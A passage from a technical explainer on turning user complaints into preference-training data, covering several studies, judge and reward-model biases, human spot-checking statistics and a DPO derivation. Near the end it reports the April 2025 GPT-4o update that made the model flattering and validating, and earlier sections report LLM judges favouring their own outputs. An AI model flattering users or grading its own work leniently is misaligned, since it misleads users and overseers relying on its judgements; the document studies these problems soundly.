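- **The loss.** RLHI used DPO, which outperformed imitation of the same replacements in the researchers' tests.
- **The test.** They measured performance on general benchmarks, whereas UserEval asks which answer a particular user would prefer.

The choice of test probably explains much of the difference between the two studies' conclusions, because RLHI's advantage over rewriting from scratch also nearly disappears on general benchmarks. Complaints help a model learn what particular users want, but they help much less with making it better at difficult requests in general.

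In a small human study of RLHI, ten people each judged 50 randomly chosen turns without knowing which model had written which answer. They preferred the model trained on complaint-guided rewrites to the untrained one 72.6% of the time. This supports the overall improvement from RLHI, but it doesn't show how much the complaints contributed, because the reported comparison does not include the model trained on rewrites from scratch. The judges were also imagining other people's preferences.

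The researchers also tested RLHI on mathematics, where they found no public collection of real conversations. They took 10,000 faulty solutions from PRM800K, a dataset in which people have marked each step of a model's solution as right or wrong. A simulated user pointed to the first bad step with a message such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error", without explaining the error or giving the answer. Llama revised its solutions using these messages and trained on the resulting pairs, this time without personas. Its average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks rose from 26.5% to 31.8%, and it improved on both of the benchmarks that cover science and general knowledge.

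Just pointing out where an error is can therefore be useful, provided the location is correct. Human annotators carefully located the errors here, but an ordinary user who could reliably find the first faulty step in a solution to a competition problem might not need the model's help. The maths results also don't include a comparison with rewrites from scratch, so they don't show how much the location of the error contributed.

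### A trained corrector

Early chatbots were poor at revising a response on request, so developers trained separate models to do it. In *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade*, Shi, Dinan and colleagues (2022) built one such system, JUICER, for BlenderBot 2, a chatbot with 3 billion parameters that could search the internet. Users of BlenderBot 2's successor clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on only 5–6% of messages, but they often complained in the conversation.

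The researchers used a dataset of about 39,000 chatbot messages with detailed human feedback. To imitate the shortage of ratings in real use, they hid the ratings and corrections for 80% of the training messages but kept the complaints. JUICER then worked in four steps.

1. The researchers trained two models on the remaining feedback. A satisfaction classifier learned to predict whether a person had liked a reply, and a reply corrector learned to turn a bad reply into a better one.
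2. The classifier labelled the replies that had no rating.
3. The corrector wrote 60 candidate replacements for each bad reply, using the conversation and the complaint. The classifier picked the candidate most likely to satisfy the user, and the researchers skipped the case if it rejected all 60.
4. They retrained the chatbot on the good replies and the corrections.

The classifier was good at using complaints to identify bad replies in this dataset. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on good and bad replies, was about 75% when it was given only the conversation and the reply, and about 95% when it was also given the user's next message. But people in the dataset always explained what was wrong with a bad reply. On conversations from a public chatbot, where users didn't have to explain what was wrong, balanced accuracy fell to 60%, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

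JUICER is a boundary case because of the data used to train its corrector. The corrector learned from 1,376 corrections that people wrote and from cases where the chatbot's next reply was better than the one the user had disliked. Some of those later replies had a human "like", while others had only the classifier's approval. People had sometimes helped produce them by suggesting a better search query or picking out the relevant search results.

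Nobody endorsed the corrector's new replies, but people had written or approved many of the examples it learned from. Its replies are therefore more closely connected to human judgement than a general model's revisions, because the corrector has seen what people consider an adequate repair of a chatbot's mistake. Adding the later replies, which had no direct human approval, to the training examples raised the word overlap between the corrector's output and human corrections from 17.1 to 21.4 on the validation set, where 100 would be a perfect match. A corrector trained on all the human corrections scored 23.4.

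JUICER also set aside complaints that seemed hard to act on, such as "You are talking nonsense!" It measured how similar in meaning each complaint was to the chatbot's next reply, on the theory that a usable complaint would influence the content of that reply. About 62% of complaints passed. Using only these improved the chatbot slightly on new topics but not on familiar ones.

Crowdworkers chatting with the original BlenderBot 2 approved of 33.2% of its replies. Training on the human corrections alone raised this to 39.4%, and JUICER raised it to 41.9%. The only version that also learned from the bad replies reached 45.5%. It used DIRECTOR, a method that trains a classifier inside the chatbot to steer it away from bad replies.

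A corrector can be trained without human-written examples. In *Self-Boosting Large Language Models with Synthetic Preference Data*, Dong, Dong and colleagues (2024) trained a "response improver" on 18,000 prompts. Given each prompt and a small model's answer, it learned to produce GPT-4 Turbo's answer. They then had the small model write thousands of new prompts and answer them, and used the improver to refine the answers. The refined versions became the chosen halves of the preference pairs. The rejected halves were the initial model's answers, none of which a person had flagged. The method resembles JUICER's, but this corrector learned from the differences between a small model's answers and GPT-4 Turbo's, whether or not people would have noticed or cared about them.

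### A stronger model

A stronger model often writes the replacement because its text is usually better. This also makes the pair harder to interpret, since the chosen and rejected responses differ in all the ways the two models differ.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *WildFeedback*, tried both approaches on the same complaints. They had GPT-4o find user messages that expressed satisfaction or dissatisfaction, using nine criteria for each. GPT-4o agreed moderately well with human annotators on dissatisfaction (a Cohen's kappa of 0.50) and better on satisfaction (0.69). It then summarised what the user wanted, for example concise and direct answers. The researchers gave this summary as an instruction to the model writing the replacement, along with a sentence telling it to be safe.

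In the first recipe, the rejected response is the one the user complained about, and GPT-4o writes the chosen one. In the second, the model being trained writes both. It answers once with the summary of the user's wishes and once without, and the answer written with the summary becomes the chosen one. The user's complaint affects this pair only through the summary. The pair doesn't include the original response, so nobody has flagged the rejected response or endorsed the chosen one.

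The second recipe gives a cleaner contrast because the same model writes both responses, so they should differ mainly in whether the model tried to satisfy the user. In the first recipe, the responses also reflect every other difference between GPT-4o and the older ChatGPT models that wrote the originals.

But the small models often failed to follow the summary. Shi, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o judge 500 pairs, using the summary as a checklist. It judged that over 70% of its own replacements matched the user's wishes better than the rejected responses did, compared with about 50% of the small models' replacements. The researchers kept all 20,281 pairs with GPT-4o replacements. They filtered the small models' pairs with the same checklist, which left between 9,194 and 11,509 pairs per model.

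They trained three small models on each kind of pair, first by imitation of the chosen responses and then with DPO. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and ordinary win rates on Arena-Hard.

| Model | Benchmark | Before training | Both halves by the model itself | Chosen half by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 3 | AlpacaEval 2 | 24.3 | 29.0 | 34.9 |
| | Arena-Hard | 15.4 | 30.1 | 32.4 |
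| Llama 3 | AlpacaEval 2 | 22.9 | 30.1 | 34.2 |
| | Arena-Hard | 20.6 | 22.1 | 32.9 |
| Qwen 2 | AlpacaEval 2 | 28.7 | 42.6 | 39.4 |
| | Arena-Hard | 24.9 | 36.1 | 27.9 |

GPT-4o's replacements worked better for Phi 3 and Llama 3, but Qwen 2 did better with its own. A weaker model can therefore be the better choice for writing replacements, even when it follows instructions less reliably, if developers can filter out its failures.

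Shi, Wang and colleagues also trained the same models on pairs that involved no complaints. They took prompts from UltraFeedback, had GPT-4o or the model itself write several responses to each, and had GPT-4o choose the best. Training on the complaint-based pairs usually gave slightly higher scores on AlpacaEval 2. When GPT-4o wrote the responses, the scores were 2.4 points higher for Phi 3 and 2.0 higher for Llama 3, but 1.2 lower for Qwen 2. When the models wrote their own, the scores were between 1.3 and 4.3 points higher. Most of the improvement in the table would therefore have happened without complaints.

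The complaints made more difference on a test set drawn from WildFeedback, much as they did in RLHI. When the judge had a checklist of the user's wishes, it preferred Llama 3 trained on the complaint-based pairs to Llama 3 trained on UltraFeedback prompts in 50.8% of cases. Without the checklist, it preferred the complaint-trained model in 45.5% of cases and the UltraFeedback model in 38.8%, with the rest tied.

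### Using the complaint without a replacement

A model can also learn from a complaint without writing a new response. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) compares the model's probabilities for the original response before and after it receives the user's next message. The paper calls this self-distillation. The model learns from a copy of itself that has seen that message, rather than from a stronger model as in ordinary distillation.

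Let $x$ be the conversation up to the response, $y$ the response and $o$ the user's next message. The developers first calculate how probable each token of $y$ is given $x$. They then add $o$ to the prompt, with a note that this is a future message from the user and should guide the answer, and calculate the probabilities of the same tokens again. Each token $y_i$ gets a score:

$$A_i = \log \frac{q_i^{\text{after}}}{q_i^{\text{before}}}, \qquad q_i^{\text{before}} = \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}), \qquad q_i^{\text{after}} = \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})$$

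Here $y_{<i}$ means the tokens before $y_i$, and the two $q_i$ are the token's probabilities before and after the model receives the user's complaint. A token's score is positive if the complaint made it more likely, and training then raises its probability. If the score is negative, training lowers the probability.

In one of their examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user replies, "I said YES or NO only." With that reply in the prompt, YES is still a sensible first word, but the model is less likely to continue past it. If the reply lowered the comma's probability from 0.6 to 0.03, the comma's score would be $\log(0.03/0.6)$, or about −3. Training would then discourage the extra words but not the correct answer.

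DPO would handle this case equally well if the replacement were YES, because both responses would open with the same word and its effects would cancel. DPO does less well when the two responses are long and worded differently. If the chosen summary of the bridge repair shares no sentences with the rejected page, DPO lowers the probability of the whole page, including its accurate statements. Self-distillation can leave the first three sentences alone and make the model less likely to continue past them.

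For a single response, the method minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_i \mathrm{KL}\Big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<i})\,\Big\|\,\bar\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, o, y_{<i})\Big)$$

The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is zero only when they are identical. The bar means the developers hold the second distribution fixed while calculating each update. The model therefore learns to imitate its own behaviour after reading the complaint, which changes as training proceeds.

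Since no model writes a new summary, none can add a false reopening date to a chosen response. The model's habits can still affect training through its reaction to the complaint. If a complaint makes the model apologetic or flattering, training may encourage some of that behaviour even when nobody has complained.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also give an idealised argument that the method serves users. They assume that people choose their next message according to how much they value it, and that the model updates on the message by Bayes' rule. The average score of a response then equals its value to the user minus a normalising term. But that term also depends on the response, so a response with a higher score may not be more valuable.

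The Bayesian assumption also fits complaints badly. "I said three sentences" is strong evidence that the previous response was too long, so a strict Bayesian who read that message would consider the full page more probable as the previous response. But the prompt presents the message as guidance for the answer, and the method depends on the model treating it that way.

The experiments are better evidence. The researchers trained four models on 14,000 WildFeedback conversations with about 50,000 user follow-ups. Qwen3-8B improved on all five tests, for example from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval 2 and from 83.9% to 85.0% on IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys explicit instructions. Two versions of the open model Olmo 3 improved slightly. Qwen3-4B made the largest gain on AlpacaEval 2, from 37.9% to 46.1%, but its score on Arena-Hard's mathematics and coding tasks fell from 9.0% to 7.8%,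 the only clear decline.

The logged responses came from older ChatGPT models, and training Qwen3-4B only to imitate them halved its AlpacaEval 2 score, to 18.9%. The gains therefore came from the users' messages and the model's interpretation of them, not from copying ChatGPT. The experiments do not include DPO on written replacements, so it is still unknown which approach makes better use of a complaint.

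Self-distillation also depends less on finding the complaints first. If somebody asks for an email and then asks for 27 times 4, the second message hardly changes the probabilities of the words in the email, so the scores stay close to zero. The researchers tested this on a larger scale with 14,000 random WildChat conversations, not selected for feedback. Qwen3-8B still improved on AlpacaEval 2, to 50.7%, but fell from 14.0% to 13.4% on the mathematics and coding tasks.

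The method can quickly adapt a model to one person. In a simulation, Qwen3-4B learned to write concise, casual summaries for a user who liked them. After 50 interactions, a judge preferred its summaries to the original model's more than 85% of the time. Qwen3-8B played both the user and the judge, which probably made the task easier. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that fast adaptation is also risky, because the method cannot distinguish an honest complaint from an attempt to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour.

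### Which feedback teaches most

A later paper, *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (Kara and Ersoy, 2026), examined what form the extra information should take. Kara and Ersoy trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 282 mathematics problems. In one version, the model's informed copy received a correct solution. In another, it received a critique that followed the model's attempt step by step, copying the correct steps word for word and repairing the wrong ones. A larger model, given the correct solution, wrote these critiques.

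With the step-by-step critiques, 35.8% of answers were correct, compared with 30.6% with the solutions and 19.7% with reinforcement learning that used only whether the final answer was right. The 5-point advantage over the solutions is tentative because the test had just 30 problems and the researchers reported the best checkpoint for each method.

The token scores suggest why. A correct solution usually differs from the model's attempt in both approach and wording. With that solution in the prompt, almost every token of the attempt became less likely, even when the attempt was entirely correct. The critiques lowered scores mainly around the error. When a critique only noted "this step is correct" without copying the step, scores were again low throughout.

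Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, found that the content of the feedback affects how much a model learns from a second attempt. A large model criticised the first attempts of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which then tried again. The researchers trained Llama to produce the improved answers without the critique. They also scored the answers, so this method does not rely on the critique alone. On a set of logic puzzles, the trained model solved 80% at the first attempt, compared with 37% after ordinary reinforcement learning. The model learned less when the researchers replaced each critique with only a statement of whether the answer was correct.

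Real complaints are closer to that bare sentence than to Kara and Ersoy's critiques. A user who writes "I said three sentences" does not copy out the parts of the page that were fine. Developers could have a model use the complaint to mark what to keep and what to cut in the response, but the model would then be deciding which parts the user had no objection to.

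## Deciding which replacements to keep

Once a model has written a replacement for every complaint, the developers have to decide which pairs to train on. They can use them all, as DRIFT does. They can ask the model that wrote the replacements to judge them, which is cheap but adds no human information. They can use a reward model instead, which adds some human information indirectly. Or they can have people read the replacements, though usually only a sample, since 20,000 careful readings would cost too much.

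Users' complaints don't show that they approve of the replacements. If the developers filter the replacements, the judge does the approving, and every bad replacement it passes becomes a chosen response. Much can depend on this step. In RLHI, the filter seems to have contributed more than the complaints did.

Suppose one in ten of the new bridge summaries contains an invented reopening date. A judge that never compares dates with the report will keep good and bad summaries at the same rate, so one in ten of those it keeps will still be wrong. If the judge favours specific details and keeps 90% of the summaries with an invented date but only 60% of the rest, filtering raises the share with a false date from 10% to 14%. Choosing the best of several candidates is even riskier. With ten candidates per complaint, there is a 65% chance that at least one contains an invented date, so a judge that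 always ranks such a summary first will choose one for about 65% of complaints.

### Do models favour their own writing?

A model that judges its own replacements may prefer them because they are its own. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) tested for this bias in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles, then asked each model to choose between its own summary and one by another model or a person, without revealing who had written the other one. The models favoured their own summaries, and GPT-4 identified its own 73.5% of the time. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 in ways that changed how well they recognised their own writing, their preference for it changed in the same direction.

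As Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge, this correlation does not prove that models prefer their own summaries because they recognise them. Swapping the order of the two summaries also reversed GPT-4's choice 25% of the time and Llama 2's 89% of the time, so many later studies run each comparison in both orders.

A model that writes good answers should often prefer its own, so researchers need to separate favouritism from quality. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used mathematics, factual questions and code, where they could check the answers, and looked at pairs in which exactly one answer was correct. On 500 maths problems, when Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer, that answer was correct about 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, the model still chose it 86% of the time.

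The 86% looks like favouritism, but a model that got a problem wrong is also badly placed to recognise the right answer, whoever wrote the wrong one. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by changing the author. Where a judge had given a worse answer than a competitor, they replaced its answer with one from another model that had also lost to that competitor. They then measured how much the judge's support for the worse answer fell:

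$$\Delta = s_J(x, o_J, o_R) - s_J(x, o_K, o_R)$$

Here $s_J(x, A, B)$ is the probability that judge $J$ votes for answer $A$ over answer $B$ to question $x$. The judge's own answer is $o_J$, the other model's losing answer is $o_K$, and the better answer is $o_R$. If Δ is zero, the judge is as likely to vote for a bad answer from another model as for a bad answer of its own.

Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier studies this way, using 37,448 comparisons, and found that only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control. Some models still clearly preferred their own answers. On the maths problems, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 54%, 20 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers, though this result comes from only 20 problems.

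A bad replacement has the same effect on the training data whether it got through because of favouritism or confusion, but the remedies differ. Hiding the author may help with favouritism, while a confused judge needs to be better at the task. Chen and colleagues found that long reasoning before the verdict reduced harmful self-preference, but Roytburg and colleagues got inconsistent results from reasoning once they applied their control.

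Nobody can look up the right answer to an open-ended request. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) handles these requests by subtracting the preference of a panel of three other strong models from the judge's preference. This removes quality differences that the panel can detect, but if all four models miss invented dates, the score will not reflect them.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested for self-preference using material with no prose style that could reveal its author. Ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each chose sets of 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 and then scored one another's choices. Two judges gave nearly everything the same scores. Among the other eight, self-preference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for the quality of each model's choices and the strictness of each judge.

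The researchers then labelled each set as either the judge's own work or another language model's, and half of these labels were false. Sets labelled as the judge's own scored about 0.4 points higher on a seven-point scale, regardless of who had chosen them. The sets contained no familiar wording, so the study cannot rule out a preference for it, but it does show that a label is enough to bias a judge.

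Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, found that changing the identity assigned to the judge has a similar effect. They had models pair either their own name or a rival's with a series of good and bad words. GPT-4o favoured GPT over Gemini in 94% of its pairings when told it was ChatGPT, but in almost none when told it was Gemini. The effects were much smaller in more realistic tasks, such as rating job candidates who had praised one model or the other, and often came to less than a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. None of these tasks had a model judge its own writing, but developers can easily keep names and authorship out of a judge's instructions.

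Model judges can still favour their own outputs when the judgement is broken into small factual checks. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked judges whether each output met individual requirements that a program could verify. On a coding benchmark, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to pass its own failures as those of unrelated models, although 97% of its verdicts were correct overall. The bias was much smaller in other judges. On simple instructions such as avoiding commas, only two of the twelve judges showed a statistically clear bias. Direct comparisons between two outputs produced more self-preference than separate checks. A majority vote by five models from different families reduced the bias but did not remove it.

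These findings are most relevant when different models write the two halves of a pair. In WildFeedback, for example, GPT-4o graded its own replacements, and some of its favourable verdicts may reflect self-preference. When a model grades a pair it wrote entirely itself, this bias does not favour either half. But the model may still overlook its own mistakes, as it can when it revises under a written principle.

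### What reward models favour

A reward model learns from human choices, but it can learn to reward a feature more than people do. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having a model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Three people compared the two versions in each of 100 pairs per feature. The researchers compared the majority verdicts with those of four reward models and three general-purpose models acting as judges.

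The models' preferences conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations, where random choices would conflict in about half. The researchers designed these pairs to expose particular biases, so 39.4% is not the error rate to expect on ordinary pairs. Reward models disagreed with people more than half the time about jargon and vagueness, and they also overvalued length. They chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time, but so did most people, and the two disagreed on only about 15% of those pairs. The general-purpose judges chose the flattering version roughly 80% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

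Some of these preferences may have started as weak patterns in the reward models' training data. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one response contained jargon, people had chosen the one with jargon 54.4% of the time. The reward models preferred jargon far more strongly. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained the models further on pairs in which the exaggerated version was the rejected response, which reduced average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%. Most of the improvement was on vagueness and jargon, while disagreement about flattery rose from 40.6% to 44.4%.

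Other attempts to correct reward models have also gone too far. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models a wrong maths solution and a correct one, which was either concise or padded. An older model favoured padding. Several newer models, whose developers had chosen training data to remove that preference, penalised padding and were more likely to rank the wrong solution above the correct one when the correct one was padded.

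All five reward models preferred a direct wrong answer to the same answer preceded by an admission of uncertainty. Adding the admission to correct answers reduced the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. In the bridge example, a summary that leaves the reopening date uncertain could score lower than one that confidently states an invented date.

Fein and colleagues partly removed this bias without retraining. They calculated the average difference between a reward model's internal activations for hedged and direct answers, then subtracted that direction from the activations before the model produced its score. The same method reduced the biases about length and answer order. It did not work well for flattery or for sensitivity to the writing styles of particular language models.

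Reward models also keep some of the values of the language models they are built from. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had ten leading reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Those built on Meta's Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement and independence, such as "freedom", while those built on Google's Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love". The original language models had the same tendencies.

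To rule out differences in preference data, Christian and colleagues trained a Llama and a Gemma model on the same 77,000 pairs with identical settings. The gap between them narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. In further runs, it took about 100,000 pairs to largely remove this gap, but even that many did not close the gap between either model and one built on Qwen.

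One-word answers are a narrow test, and these preferences may not affect which summary of a council report gets the highest score. They could matter for requests that involve values, such as advice on whether to take a better job far from one's family. Two developers with the same complaints, replacements and human preference data might then keep different replacements because they built their reward models on different base models.

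### Letting the model reward itself

Some developers dispense with the separate reward model. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, used one model as both writer and judge. They first trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and on 1,630 examples of judging, which they kept only if the scores agreed with people's rankings. The rest of the procedure needed no human labels:

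1. A fixed model wrote new prompts.
2. The model in training wrote four answers to each prompt.
3. It scored each answer out of five, three times, and the researchers averaged the scores.
4. They paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one and trained the model on the pairs with DPO.

They then repeated the process with the new model. Its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 9.9% before the first round to 20.4% after the second. Its agreement with human rankings also rose, from 78.7% to 81.7%, without new human labels. This gain was small compared with the effect of the 1,630 human-checked examples, which had raised agreement from 65.1% to 78.7%.

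The judging instructions had a large effect too. With the same model, Yuan and colleagues obtained 65.1% agreement when the instructions listed criteria worth a point each, but only 26.6% when they used a multiple-choice scale. The list gave one point for answering "directly and comprehensively", which may help explain why the model's answers more than doubled in average length.

*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports that under this method the chosen and rejected answers grew more alike and the gap between their scores shrank ninefold, which left DPO with little to learn from. The paper proposes keeping the answers different by drawing them from past and future versions of the model. Complaints offer a simpler way to do this, because the rejected answer can be an older response that a user disliked.

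Self-rewarding also works poorly in mathematics. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) has the model compare individual steps of a solution instead of scoring the whole answer. The paper also describes an earlier fix, in which the model evaluates its own judgements as well as its answers. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) trains the model so that its internal measures of quality agree.

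These repairs may make the judge more accurate, but they add no new information about what people want. The limitation is clearest in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), which offers mathematical guarantees for a version where the reward is just the log-probability the model gives its own answer. Training then makes likely answers more likely, which helps when the model is usually right. But if the model gives a higher probability to an answer with an invented reopening date than to one that omits the date, training reinforces the invention.

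### Checking a sample

People can supply the missing approval without reading every pair. One useful check is to ask readers to choose between the replacement and the flagged response, shown in random order, without telling them which one drew the complaint. Knowing that would give them an obvious reason to choose the other.

A replacement can win this comparison and still be bad, since a user has already rejected the other response. Readers should therefore also say whether the replacement is acceptable on its own, which for the bridge summary means checking it against the council report. The developers should discard or correct a replacement that wins but is unacceptable. If an acceptable replacement loses, the original complaint may have been mistaken or peculiar to one user.

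Suppose people check 300 randomly selected replacements and find all of them acceptable. If the true failure rate were 1%, the probability of seeing no failures would be

$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.049$$

The developers can therefore be about 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than 1%. A single failure would raise that limit to about 1.6%. In a dataset of 20,000 replacements, a 1% failure rate would still mean 200 bad responses on the chosen side. The limit also covers only the faults readers notice. If they would notice only half of the invented dates, the limit for invented dates after 300 clean checks would be 2%.

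The comparison needs a different calculation. If readers prefer the replacement in 120 of 200 pairs, its win rate is 60%, with a 95% margin of error of

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{200}} \approx 0.068$$

or about 7 percentage points. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 53% to 67%. Halving the margin takes four times as many pairs. Yuan and colleagues used only 50 prompts for their human evaluation, with three of the researchers judging each pair of answers. A sample that small has a margin of up to 14 points, which is good enough to confirm a large improvement but not to measure a modest one.

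A 60% win rate would be disappointing for this kind of data, even though it is above chance. Without ties, readers would have preferred the flagged response in the other 40% of pairs, and training on those pairs would teach the model the opposite of what readers wanted.

Lambert puts the price of a human preference at a dollar or more, so 300 checks would cost at least $300, and probably more if readers have to verify facts. Developers can spend part of that budget on a random sample, which gives a fair estimate of the error rate in the whole dataset, and the rest on pairs that are more likely to be wrong. One way to find these is to look for pairs on which judges disagree. Pombal and colleagues found that low agreement helped identify the requirements most affected by self-preference.

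The doubtful pairs will have a higher rate of failures than the dataset as a whole, so the developers should not count them as a random sample. They can correct for this if they record each pair's probability of selection. A pair with a one-in-ten chance of selection then counts as ten pairs, and a pair that was certain to be selected counts as one.

Developers can also train a model to decide which comparisons people should make. The system in *Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda et al., 2024) predicts how well a reward model would perform after training on different mixtures of human and model labels, then chooses the mixture with the best predicted result. The chosen mixtures produced better reward models than human labels or model labels alone. Human labels helped most on prompts that were moderately complex or raised moderate safety concerns.

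### Using a few human labels to correct many model labels

Besides removing bad pairs from the sample, the human checks help developers estimate how many unread replacements are bad. If people reject 10% of the replacements they read, about 10% of the unread ones are probably bad too, and developers can adjust the training to account for that. *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this, called DeDPO, and tests it on image generators.

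A model first labels every pair, and people label a random subset. DeDPO uses the model's label on the pairs that people have not seen. On the others, it replaces the label with

$$w = \hat g + \frac{n}{n_h}\,(z - \hat g)$$

Here $\hat g$ is the model's label and $z$ is the human label, where 1 means the first response is better and 0 means the second is. People have labelled $n_h$ of the $n$ pairs. The formula leaves the label unchanged when the human and the model agree, and overcorrects it when they disagree to make up for similar mistakes on pairs nobody checked.

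Keeping every replacement is equivalent to using a model that labels every pair 1. Suppose there are 5,000 pairs and people check 1,250 of them, so $n/n_h$ is 4. Where a person prefers the replacement, the label stays 1. Where a person prefers the flagged response, it becomes 1 + 4(0 − 1), or −3. If people reject 10% of the replacements they check, the checked pairs have an average label of 0.6. The other three-quarters of the pairs keep a label of 1, so the average for the whole dataset is 0.9, which matches the share of checked replacements that people preferred. Mixing the human and model labels without the factor of 4 would give 0.975.

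The formula gets the average right, but it does not identify the bad replacements among the unread pairs. To find those, the model has to learn from the checked examples what bad replacements have in common. Each verdict also carries a lot of weight when people check few pairs. If they check only 300 of the 5,000, the formula multiplies every disagreement by about 17, including those caused by careless reading.

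Pham and colleagues tested DeDPO with 1,250 human-labelled pairs of images and 3,750 pairs labelled by Qwen2.5-VL, an image-reading model. Qwen agreed with people on 83% of pairs in the dataset where the correction helped more. About 20 raters then compared images from the trained generators without knowing which generator had made each image. Excluding ties, they preferred DeDPO to simple mixing 54.1% of the time (95% confidence interval 50.4% to 57.7%). A generator trained on 5,000 human labels beat DeDPO by a similarly narrow margin.

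The correction was least useful when the generator being trained also supplied the labels. The mathematical guarantee requires the labeller to be independent of the training data. If the labeller has learned from the human-checked pairs, it will tend to agree with people on those pairs and still make mistakes on the rest, so the correction will be too small. This is a reason to use an outside judge for replacements. It is not yet known whether DeDPO works as well on long texts with complaints.

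### When human approval makes things worse

All of these checks depend on people's approval being a good guide. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then widely used in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more flattering and more willing to validate users' doubts, anger and impulsive decisions. It began withdrawing the update three days later.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, OpenAI explained that the update had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed that the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check, and that user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable answers. The clicks were therefore one likely cause among several, and OpenAI did not give a figure for their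 contribution.

Users who received the update in a trial before the full release also seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and went ahead with the release.

Training on complaints can go wrong in the same way. If a user clicks thumbs-down because the model corrected a mistake, the accurate response becomes the rejected one, and a more agreeable replacement may become the chosen one. The same user would probably confirm this error if asked to compare the two. Readers with no stake in the conversation are a better choice. In the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, paid readers chose the flattering version only about half the time. Disinterested readers would still need to check whether the original correction was true, because a polite replacement that leaves the user's mistake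 in place can look acceptable to someone who doesn't know the answer.

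## Calculating what the pairs train the model towards

Developers can calculate what a model would learn from preference pairs in an idealised case, though nobody can work this out by reading 20,000 of them. If the pairs are unlimited and the model is flexible enough to fit them perfectly, DPO leads to one particular distribution over responses, called the target. The target depends on β, how often the reference model writes each response, and how often each response appears as chosen and as rejected.

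### Deriving the target

For a single prompt, let $p(y)$ be the probability that a chosen response is $y$, and $q(y)$ the probability that a rejected response is $y$. Assume for now that the two responses in a pair are independent, so the flagged response doesn't affect which replacement it gets.

For any two responses $a$ and $b$, a pair has $a$ chosen and $b$ rejected with probability $p(a)q(b)$, and the reverse with probability $p(b)q(a)$. If $a$ makes up 30% of the chosen responses and 10% of the rejected ones, while $b$ makes up 20% of each, these probabilities are 6% and 2%. Response $a$ is therefore the chosen one in three-quarters of the pairs that contain both.

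DPO predicts this win rate as $\sigma(m)$, where $m = \beta[h(a) - h(b)]$. Together, the two kinds of pair add this much to the average loss:

$$-\,p(a)\,q(b)\log\sigma(m)\;-\;p(b)\,q(a)\log\sigma(-m)$$

Setting the derivative to zero shows that the loss is lowest when the predicted odds equal the actual odds:

$$e^{m} = \frac{p(a)\,q(b)}{p(b)\,q(a)}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad m = \log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)} - \log\frac{p(b)}{q(b)}$$

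In the example the odds are 3 to 1, so the best margin is log 3, or about 1.1.

Every two responses have a best margin of their own, and in principle these could conflict. They don't, because each one is a difference between two values of the same quantity, $\log (p/q)$. The model can fit them all at once by making $\beta h(y)$ equal to $\log (p(y)/q(y))$ plus a constant. Since $h(y)$ is the logarithm of $\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, dividing by β and taking exponentials gives the target:

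$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Here $Z$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

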